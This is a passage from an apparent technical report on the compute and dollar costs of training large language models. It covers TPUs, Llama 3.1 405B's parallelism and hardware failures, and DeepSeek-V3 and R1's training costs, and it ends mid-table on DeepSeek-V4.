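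The same calculation gives $60 million if each chip is priced like an equivalent GPU, which is still less than a third of the cloud estimate. Making its own chips therefore explains only part of Google's cost advantage. Any company that owns its hardware and keeps it in use would have much of the rest.

The formula gives $3.2 million for PaLM if the chips were new, with a range of $1.4 million to $7.6 million because the chip price is uncertain. Electricity would add a few hundred thousand dollars. Buying the 6,144 chips, with servers and network, would have cost about $64 million.

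The low figures can understate Google's costs in two ways. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out that Google paid to develop the TPU before any run could benefit from it. And if customers are waiting for TPUs, Google gives up rent on every hour it uses for its own models, so the cloud price is closer to what the run costs Google.

Cheap chips also make other costs a larger share of the total. Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff accounted for 49% of Gemini Ultra's development cost, the highest share of the four models they examined. They think this is unusual for a frontier model, and that their method may have overcounted the work of Gemini's 941 listed contributors.

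### TPUs in 2026

Google used to release a new TPU every two years. In 2026 it released two, according to Peddie (2026) in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*, and its parent company, Alphabet, expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduces the latest generation as two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models and for reinforcement learning.

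Tom's Hardware reports that a TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips and a peak speed of 121 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but that speed is for 4-bit numbers. If speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, as it roughly does on NVIDIA's chips, each TPU 8t reaches about 3,200 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, over 11 times as much as a TPU v4. One pod at 40% utilisation could then repeat PaLM's training in about two and a half days.

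Google has also built a new network, Virgo, for traffic between pods. Earlier TPUs used the company's general data-centre network for this, according to ServeTheHome. StorageReview reports that Virgo can join 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data centre, with up to four times the previous bandwidth per chip.

Most of the chips now reaching customers may still be from the previous generation, Ironwood. Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs and supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that their combined computing power was equivalent to that of 2 million H100s, twice the second quarter's total. Computing power grew more than the number of chips because the newer chips are faster.

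That comparison depends on the number format. Epoch AI converts chips by their top speed on 8-bit numbers, not 16-bit ones. The choice makes little difference for recent TPUs, but it matters for the TPU v4, which is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, because the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. PaLM's 6,144 chips equal about 1,700 H100s by 16-bit speed and 850 by 8-bit speed.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has become one of the largest users of TPUs outside Google. In April 2026 it agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 (data-centre capacity is usually given as electrical power), its biggest computing commitment up to then, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. By September, Broadcom was planning for 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic the following year and another 10 the year after, according to Futurum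 Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing showed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This money will pay for serving customers as well as for training, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of any one model.

OpenAI plans to buy TPUs too, and Oracle will rent them out. Google has also started selling them to companies for use in their own data centres (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). If sale prices become public, analysts will no longer have to infer a TPU's value from GPU prices. Only Google will still get TPUs at manufacturing cost, since its customers also pay its margin.

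## Llama 3.1 405B: a run on 16,384 GPUs

Llama 3.1 405B is a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024. Anyone can download the parameters, and in Meta's tests the model performed about as well as GPT-4. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs and published how much data and how many GPU-hours it used, how it divided the work among the chips, and which faults interrupted the run. No other developer has described a GPU run of this size in as much detail.

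### Operations and GPU-hours

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 15.6 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND rule, the training compute was

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total, which is 15 times PaLM's and about 120 times GPT-3's.

Meta chose the model's size from small test runs, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for Chinchilla. It found the best size for budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25, which predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained the final model on 39 tokens per parameter, almost twice the Chinchilla ratio but close to optimal for Meta's data. It trained only the smaller Llama 3 models far past the optimum.

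The run took 30.84 million H100-hours, according to the model card in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. On 16,384 GPUs, that is 78 days. The overall utilisation follows from the H100's dense 16-bit peak:

- 30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP
- 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 1.1 × 10^26 = 35%

Meta reports utilization of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. Like PaLM's, these figures leave out lost time, which probably explains most of the difference. Meta says only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If it was exactly 90%, the 41% that Meta measured on 16,384 GPUs falls to 37% when lost time is included.

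The rest may come from how operations are counted. The 6ND rule leaves out part of attention, and including it adds about 4% to the operations and brings the overall share to 36%. In a benchmark for the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than the rule gives and would make the share 38%. But NVIDIA's figure fits a formula that includes attention to later tokens, which language models don't compute. Meta does not explain which operations its percentages include. It is also unclear whether its 15.6 trillion tokens include some 800 billion from a later training stage on long texts. If they don't, the run took at least 5% more operations than Meta's total.

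Utilization of 41% was normal for H100s at the time. NVIDIA reached the same figure when training Nemotron-4 340B on 6,144 GPUs, according to slides by Narayanan. Meta engineers reported in a talk for @Scale (2024) that each GPU did almost three times as many operations per second as in the training of Llama 2. The faster chip accounts for the whole gain, because Llama 2 was trained on A100s and an H100's peak is 3.2 times as high.

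Because Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is public, the model can be used to test methods of estimating compute that developers don't disclose. Epoch AI applied its benchmark-based method to the model as if its compute were unknown and got 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. When it also withheld the smaller Llama 3 models, it got 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates are fairly close to the published figure, but across all the models in the test, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

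### Why the model does not fit on one GPU

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each, the parameters take up 810 gigabytes and would fill more than ten GPUs. Training needs several times as much. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up what a developer has to store for every parameter:

| Stored item | Bytes per parameter | Total for 405 billion parameters |
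|---|---|---|
| Parameter at 16 bits | 2 | 0.81 terabytes |
| Gradient at 16 bits | 2 | 0.81 terabytes |
| Second copy of the parameter at 32 bits | 4 | 1.62 terabytes |
| Two running averages for the optimiser | 8 | 3.24 terabytes |
| All of these | 16 | 6.48 terabytes |

The 32-bit copy is needed because an update is often so small relative to its parameter that 16-bit rounding would erase it. The running averages come from Adam, the most common optimiser, which averages each parameter's recent gradients and their squares to calculate how far to move the parameter.

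This alone would fill 81 H100s, or 92 with the 32-bit gradients that Meta used for stability. The intermediate results of the forward pass need memory too. For GPT-2, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that these results take about 60 gigabytes for 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each, compared with 24 gigabytes for everything in the table. In practice, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a set of training scripts from 2025, needs at least 576 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

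### Sharding the stored state

In plain data parallelism, every GPU stores a full copy of the model, its gradients and its optimiser state, although the copies are identical after each update. Rajbhandari and colleagues removed this duplication by sharding, in which each GPU stores only one slice of the whole. In their example, a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs takes 120 gigabytes per GPU without sharding. Sharding the optimiser state cuts this to 31 gigabytes, sharding the gradients as well cuts it to 17, and sharding the parameters too cuts it to 1.9.

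Sharding the optimiser state and gradients adds no traffic between GPUs. GPUs normally average their gradients in two exchanges. In the first, each GPU collects the sum for one slice of the gradients, and in the second, the GPUs send the finished slices to one another. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) puts the traffic in each exchange at (N − 1)/N times the size of the data for each of N GPUs. With sharding, each GPU updates its slice of the parameters after the first exchange, and the second carries the updated parameters instead of gradients.

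If the GPUs also discard the parameters outside their own slice, they have to fetch them once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. With the exchange of gradients, that makes three exchanges instead of two, or 50% more traffic. Meta avoided the second fetch by keeping the parameters in memory until the backward pass was over.

Meta spread each copy of Llama over 128 GPUs, so each GPU handled about 3.2 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the parameters, gradients and optimiser state would have taken up 51 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes. Sharding the gradients and optimiser state across 128 copies reduced that to about 7 gigabytes. This and other memory savings left enough room to store the intermediate results for 8,192-token texts, so Meta never had to recalculate them. Recalculation had added about 25% to the arithmetic for PaLM.

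### Pipeline parallelism and its bubble

The 128 GPUs that hold a copy of the model form 16 groups of eight. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across the eight GPUs of a group. Pipeline parallelism gives each group different layers, and each group passes its results to the next.

If a whole batch went through the pipeline at once, only one group would be working at any time, so developers cut the batch into micro-batches. As soon as the first group has passed on one micro-batch, it starts on the next. But the last group still has nothing to do at the beginning of a step, and groups run out of work at different times at the end. This idle time is called the bubble. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the ratio of idle time to working time as (p − 1)/m for p groups and m micro-batches. With 16 groups and 16 micro-batches, the ratio is 94%,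 so the GPUs would be idle for almost half the step.

Meta reduced the bubble with an interleaved schedule, a method from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). Each group holds v small chunks of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large block, and every micro-batch travels around the pipeline v times. A chunk takes only 1/v as long as the block, so the next group can start sooner:

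bubble ÷ working time = (p − 1)/(v × m)

The disadvantage is that the groups have to pass on results more often.

Meta does not give v, but it follows from the layout. The model has 126 layers. To balance the work, Meta removed one layer each from the first and last chunks, leaving only the embedding in the first and the final prediction in the last. Every other chunk must therefore hold one layer, so there are 128 chunks, or eight per group. If each micro-batch is one text, the bubble on 16,384 GPUs was 15/(8 × 16), or 12% of the working time.

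| GPUs | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Tokens per text | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 38% |

The four middle columns show how many ways Meta divided the work by each method. Their product in each row is the number of GPUs. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens when it doubled the number of GPUs, so each copy of the model received 16 texts per step instead of 32. By the formula, the bubble grew from 6% to 12%, which is enough to lower utilisation from 43% to 41%.

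Small batches probably slowed the early part of the run too. Meta started with 4 million tokens per batch for stability, soon doubled this, and moved to 16 million only after 2.87 trillion tokens. If Meta was already using all 16,384 GPUs, the bubble was 23% for most of that period, which would help explain the low overall share.

### Splitting long texts

After the main stage, Meta trained the model on longer and longer texts, up to 131,072 tokens. It left this until late because attention between tokens takes much more compute on long texts, adding 67% to the 6ND count at full length, compared with 4% at 8,192 tokens. The intermediate results also grow with the text, so Meta used context parallelism, which divided each text among 16 groups of GPUs.

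A token near the end of the text attends to far more tokens than one near the beginning, so cutting the text into 16 consecutive pieces would divide the work unevenly. Meta therefore cut it into 32 pieces and gave each group two. One group took the first and last pieces, the next took the second and second-to-last, and so on. Every pair requires about the same amount of attention computation.

In each layer, a group also needs information about tokens that other groups hold. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token, then compares queries with keys to set how much weight each value gets. Each group collects the keys and values for the whole text, but calculates attention only for its own queries. The GPUs have to wait for this exchange, but it is small because Llama has only eight sets of keys and values, compared with 128 sets of queries. The data exchanged also grow only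 in proportion to the length of the text, while the attention calculation grows with the square of the length.

### Which method uses which links

Meta gave the fastest links to the methods that keep GPUs waiting most often:

| Method | What the GPUs exchange | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial sums, several times per layer | NVLink, which joins the eight GPUs in a server |
| Context parallelism | Keys and values in each layer | Network between servers, over short distances where possible |
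| Pipeline parallelism | Results at the end of each chunk | Network between servers |
| Data parallelism with sharding | Gradients and parameters | Network across the whole cluster |

Data parallelism can use the slowest links because its traffic overlaps with other work. GPUs can fetch parameters in advance and send one layer's gradients while calculating another's.

The network had the same hierarchy. A pod of 3,072 GPUs had full bandwidth between all its servers, but the links between pods could carry only a seventh of the traffic the GPUs could generate. A 128-GPU copy of the model fit inside a pod, so only data-parallel traffic had to cross between pods.

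Communication between GPUs can be a bottleneck on much smaller clusters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter model, where communication mattered more than the chips' peak speed. Training on 4,096 GPUs was about 80% as efficient as on a small number of GPUs, and it reached that level only after the engineers had tuned the model, the software and the network.

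Meta has to connect several buildings to form clusters of over 100,000 GPUs. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) report in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* that a message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. Meta raised the bandwidth between sections of the network from 1/7 of full bandwidth to 1/2.8. New communication software shortened the training steps of Llama 4 models by up to 12%.

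### 419 failures in 54 days

During 54 days of the run, training stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected and came once every 3.1 hours on average. Meta attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and GPU memory another 72. Meta says that GPU problems of all kinds caused 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions, but the counts in its table add up to 268, or 64%.

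A single broken GPU can stop the other 16,383 because they all need its results to finish the step. Software handled nearly all the failures, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. Recovery is sometimes slower, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives a range of several hours to days for finding a fault and resuming training.

To limit the loss, Meta regularly saved checkpoints with the parameters and optimiser state. After a failure, training restarts from the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, give a formula for the share of time that goes into useful training when a job does not have to queue for GPUs:

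useful share ≈ (1 − (u + t/2)/F) ÷ (1 + w/t)

F is the average time between failures, u the time to restart, t the time between checkpoints and w the pause for saving one. A failure costs t/2 of repeated work because it comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Saving more often reduces this loss but adds pauses. The best interval is approximately

t = √(2 × w × F)

Meta does not give the restart time (u) or the time to save a checkpoint (w) for Llama. Kokolis and colleagues often assume five minutes for each on Meta's research clusters. With a failure every 186 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints would then be 43 minutes, and the useful share of time only 77%. If saving took 10 seconds and restarting still took five minutes, the best interval would be 8 minutes and the useful share 93%. Meta's figure of over 90% therefore suggests that training paused only very briefly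 for each save. This is plausible, since Meta's storage system could take in 2 terabytes per second, enough to save 12 bytes for every parameter in under three seconds.

### Failures at 100,000 GPUs

If each server fails at a constant rate, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues found this pattern in jobs with 32 to 4,096 GPUs. At Llama's rate of one failure every 3.1 hours on 16,384 GPUs, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes.

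The estimate depends on how reliable the servers are. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give a much lower failure rate for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs:

| Source of the failure rate | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's A100 research cluster | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
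| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Later job on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues nevertheless expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Restarting that many takes up to 10 minutes, partly because connecting the GPUs takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. That can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%, before subtracting the time spent repeating lost steps. With a failure every 50 minutes, the same calculation gives 80%, so the case for a new method depends heavily on the failure rate.

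Their solution is to let the rest of the cluster continue. They divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the other 11 train on. The repaired group then copies the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes gradients of zero for one step, after which all the copies are identical again. In a test, the whole cluster stood still for about 3 minutes per failure instead of 10. For the remaining 7 minutes of the repair it ran at 11/12 of its capacity, so the useful share is

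(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The evidence for this is one short experiment in which the engineers shut down a group on purpose. They tested the effect on model quality only with small models on 256 GPUs and found no lasting harm.

While it was running, the large cluster reached about 450 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, compared with 400 trillion for Llama's run on 16,384 GPUs. At that speed, with 80% of its time spent on useful training, it could repeat Llama's training in about 12 days.

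Some faults are harder to notice than a crash. In the 32,000-GPU job, wrong or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to huge values. Finding the cause of such errors took several hours to several days.

### The price

The 30.84 million GPU-hours would cost $62 million at $2 each, or $85 million at the October 2026 rate of $2.74. Meta used its own GPUs, so its amortised cost was probably lower. Each GPU can draw 700 watts, so the GPUs used at most 21.6 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $2.2 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and the rest of the servers would add to this.

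The $62 million already includes downtime, if Meta counted all the hours for which it reserved the GPUs. It excludes the 8.5 million GPU-hours for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which would cost another $17 million. It also excludes earlier experiments. Applying the multiplier of 1.2 to 4 from Cottier and colleagues gives $74 million to $250 million for all the computing behind the 405B model. Salaries and data are extra. After pretraining, Meta did six rounds of further training and paid people to compare the model's answers in each round.

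Lower precision could make the same run much cheaper. NVIDIA's scripts for Llama 3.1 405B can train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the H100's peak speed. In NVIDIA's example, a step with 252 texts takes 12.8 seconds. If that was on 576 GPUs, the minimum for the scripts, each GPU did about 740 trillion FLOP/s by NVIDIA's count of operations. At that speed, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 15.5 million GPU-hours and cost $31 million. But the example covers only 50 steps, so it doesn't show how good a finished model would be. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would also have more failures and more traffic between GPUs to slow it down.

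Changing the model can save even more. The final run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on weaker H800s, less than a tenth of Llama's total (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

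## DeepSeek-V3: the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek-V3 is a language model that DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released in December 2024 for anyone to download. In DeepSeek's own tests it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best models of the time. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. In January 2025, NVIDIA lost $593 billion in market value in one day as investors worried about cheap Chinese AI. The $5.576 million is believable for one training run, but many people took it for the cost of developing the model, which DeepSeek had not tried to estimate.

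### What DeepSeek counted

DeepSeek gives the cost of each stage in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts, up to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

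The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA designed for China when the US restricted exports. DeepSeek trained on its own cluster of 2,048 GPUs, so the $2 is an assumed rental price, not what it paid. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the cloud provider RunPod charged $2.49 to $2.69 per H100-hour in April 2026. At those prices, training V3 would cost $6.9 million to $7.5 million.

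On the same page as the total, DeepSeek writes that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see how much it matters.) To test its 8-bit arithmetic, for example, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours, or $360,000, per trillion tokens, so each of these smaller runs probably cost less than that, but a few of them would still add noticeably to the $5.6 million total.

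The $10,000 for the last stage is also low because V3 learned from worked solutions generated by a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, which could already reason well. The table does not include the cost of training that model.

### Do the hours fit the operations?

V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

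The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other GPUs more slowly. At its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 2.664 million GPU-hours could supply 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so utilisation was 35%. V3 did most of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, and utilisation measured against that peak was 17%. Neither figure is high enough to suggest that the hours were understated. Epoch AI did the same calculation and called the reported hours "if anything high" for such a model.

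*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to reach a similar estimate of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It prices those hours at only $2.9 million, or about $1.16 each. Apertus-70B, a dense Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, offers another check. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and took roughly 6 million H200-hours, according to the table of training costs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). It has 1.9 times as many active parameters as V3 and took 2.2 times as many hours.

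These checks depend on the number of tokens, which only DeepSeek can confirm. Outsiders can verify the number of active parameters from the published model.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B shows where the savings came from:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
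| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 11.1 |

GPU-hours fell by almost exactly the same proportion as operations, since both models averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. V3 was cheap because it needed fewer operations, not because DeepSeek's GPUs performed more of them per hour.

### Mixture of experts

Most parameters of a standard transformer are in its feedforward layers, and every token passes through all of them. In a mixture of experts, many small feedforward networks, the experts, replace each large one, and a token passes through only a few. For each token, V3 does the following in almost every layer:

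1. It compares the token's list of numbers with a list that represents each expert, which gives a score for every expert.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It runs the token through those eight, and through a shared expert that all tokens use.
4. It adds up the results, giving more weight to the selected experts with higher scores.

Different tokens go to different experts, so all 671 billion parameters are trained, though each token uses only 5.5% of them. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same text, 18 times as much as V3. At V3's speed and price, that would have cost about $97 million. The dense model would probably have been better, so the factor of 18 overstates the gain in efficiency.

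The method works badly if a few experts receive most of the tokens. Other GPUs then have to wait for the ones that hold the busy experts, and the neglected experts learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training error, but a strong penalty makes the model worse because the parameters are then adjusted to balance the load at the expense of the real task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts a token goes to, not how much weight their results get. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

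A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory, since the GPUs must still store all 671 billion parameters. It also requires a lot of communication between GPUs, because in each mixture-of-experts layer, every token's data must be sent to the GPUs that hold its experts and back.

### 8-bit arithmetic

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Programs usually scale a whole matrix by one factor so that its largest entry just fits the 8-bit range. A single unusually large entry then shrinks all the others towards zero, where they are lost to rounding.

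DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so a large entry reduces precision only within its own group. The groups are 128 numbers long for the data passing through the network and 128 by 128 for the parameters.

The second problem was that the H800's tensor cores add imprecisely. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and when the inputs have 8 bits, the cores keep only about 14 bits of the running sum. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. The program therefore moves the partial sum to the GPU's ordinary 32-bit circuits after every 128 products.

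DeepSeek also used more bits for the parts most sensitive to rounding, including attention and the choice of experts, and for the master copy of the parameters. In the test runs on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. That is good evidence that 8-bit training did little harm, though DeepSeek did not repeat the comparison at V3's full size.

### Hiding the traffic

DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Because the H800's links are slow, moving tokens between GPUs took about as long as the calculations, so the GPUs would have been idle around half the time if they had waited for every transfer.

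DeepSeek's solution, DualPipe, is a schedule for pipeline parallelism. Each GPU works on two micro-batches at once, one in its forward pass and the other in its backward pass. While one micro-batch's tokens are travelling to their experts, the GPU calculates for the other. DualPipe also feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, which shrinks the bubble, or idle time:

- ordinary schedule: (p − 1) × (F + B)
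- DualPipe: (p/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

Here p is the number of pipeline stages, F the time for a forward pass through one stage, B the time for a backward pass, W the part of B spent calculating gradients for the parameters, and FB the time for a forward and a backward pass run together. V3 used 16 stages. If F is one unit of time, B two, W one and FB three, the idle time falls from 45 units to 14, but the GPUs have to hold two copies of the parameters.

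DeepSeek also limited traffic between servers by sending each token to experts on at most four of them. The token crosses the slower network once per server, and the links inside each server, which are about three times as fast, carry it to the right GPUs.

V3's GPUs did no more operations per hour than Llama's, so 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe probably only made up for the slow links and the extra traffic. Without these two techniques, much of the saving from the mixture of experts would have been lost.

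### Compressed attention memory

When a model writes text, it keeps a key and a value for every earlier token in memory so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For long texts this takes a lot of memory. V3 instead stores one short list of numbers per token and a small key that records the token's position. Trained matrices expand the list into full keys and values when the model computes attention. DeepSeek calls this multi-head latent attention.

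Josephson counts it among the improvements that let DeepSeek train V3 with so little compute, but DeepSeek introduced it mainly to make the finished model cheaper to run. In training it helps only indirectly, by saving memory. The GPUs can discard the expanded keys and values after the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. This and other memory savings let DeepSeek train without tensor parallelism, which requires heavy communication between GPUs.

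### The reaction of January 2025

The $5.576 million figure had been public for about a month when investors reacted. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step, and a free assistant app. By Monday 27 January, the app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. NVIDIA's shares fell by just under 17% that day, reducing its market value by $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Nasdaq index lost 3.1%. Fortune (2025) reported that Broadcom fell by over 19% and TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's chips, by more than 15%.

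Investors worried that cheap models would threaten the companies that dominated AI. For NVIDIA, this makes sense only if developers who need fewer GPUs per model also buy fewer GPUs overall. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted by Josephson, argued instead that companies put efficiency gains into training smarter models and usually end up spending more. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm quoted by OODA Loop, saw demand from the new models already affecting H100 and H200 prices, an early sign in favor of Amodei's view.

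### What DeepSeek spent in total

SemiAnalysis also made the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware. It wrote in its newsletter that the company had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. It estimated about $1.6 billion for the servers and $944 million for operating them. OODA Loop's summary of the analysis gives a total of about 50,000 GPUs of these types and a lower server cost of $1.3 billion, including over $500 million for GPUs.

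The evidence for these numbers is hard to judge because SemiAnalysis refers readers to its own model of the chip market for the details. DeepSeek also shares the GPUs with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses some of them for trading, so the $1.6 billion is not all spending on AI, let alone on V3.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not contradict the $5.576 million figure. The V3 run used 2,048 GPUs, or 4% of a stock of 50,000, for about 57 days. SemiAnalysis's totals imply an average of $26,000 to $32,000 per GPU, so buying that cluster would cost $53 million to $66 million. Under Cottier and colleagues' amortisation formula, the run's share of this is about $3 million, excluding electricity. Multiplying the $5.576 million by their factor of 1.2 to 4 for experiments and failed runs gives $6.7 million to $22 million for all the computing behind V3 at DeepSeek's rental price, excluding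 salaries and data. DeepSeek's engineers wrote much of their training software themselves, so salaries may have been a large part of the real cost.

There is also a dispute over which chips DeepSeek has. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export ban, as CTV News reported, while NVIDIA said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The answer matters for export policy but hardly affects the cost estimate, because an H100 calculates no faster than an H800. A run on H100s would have saved time only through the faster links between chips.

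DeepSeek can fairly say that it never claimed to have developed V3 for $5.6 million. Alongside the total, it listed the costs it had left out, which few developers do. But it also called the sum "our total training costs", and readers who saw only those words could easily mistake it for the full cost of development.

### R1: another $294,000

DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* printed the study by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1 started from V3's pretrained parameters. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards correct answers. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), divides the cost into three parts, again at an assumed $2 per H800-hour:

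| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first version trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU-hours are consistent with the run times on 512 GPUs, which were 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 for R1. CTV News mentions only the 80 hours, which account for less than a third of the cost.

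The $294,000 total for R1 excludes the cost of training V3, the model it was built on. Adding that cost gives $5.87 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 alone of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Estimates that high cannot be for just the final training run unless DeepSeek misreported the amount of training data or the GPU hours. The $294,000 also excludes earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, chips that DeepSeek had not previously admitted owning.

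Some people at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had made another hidden saving by training R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that V3's web data would include some AI-generated text, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out copying but thought other laboratories' replications suggested that DeepSeek had not needed to do it.

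R1's cost is similar to that of another Chinese model, MiniMax's M1, and both figures cover only one stage of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that MiniMax spent about $530,000 on M1's reinforcement learning, which ran for three weeks on 512 H800s.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

In 2026 DeepSeek released two V4 models, again as mixtures of experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives their active parameters and training tokens, so the 6ND rule applies. The last column prices them as if DeepSeek had trained them at V3's speed and at $2 per GPU-hour:

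| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Cost at V3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
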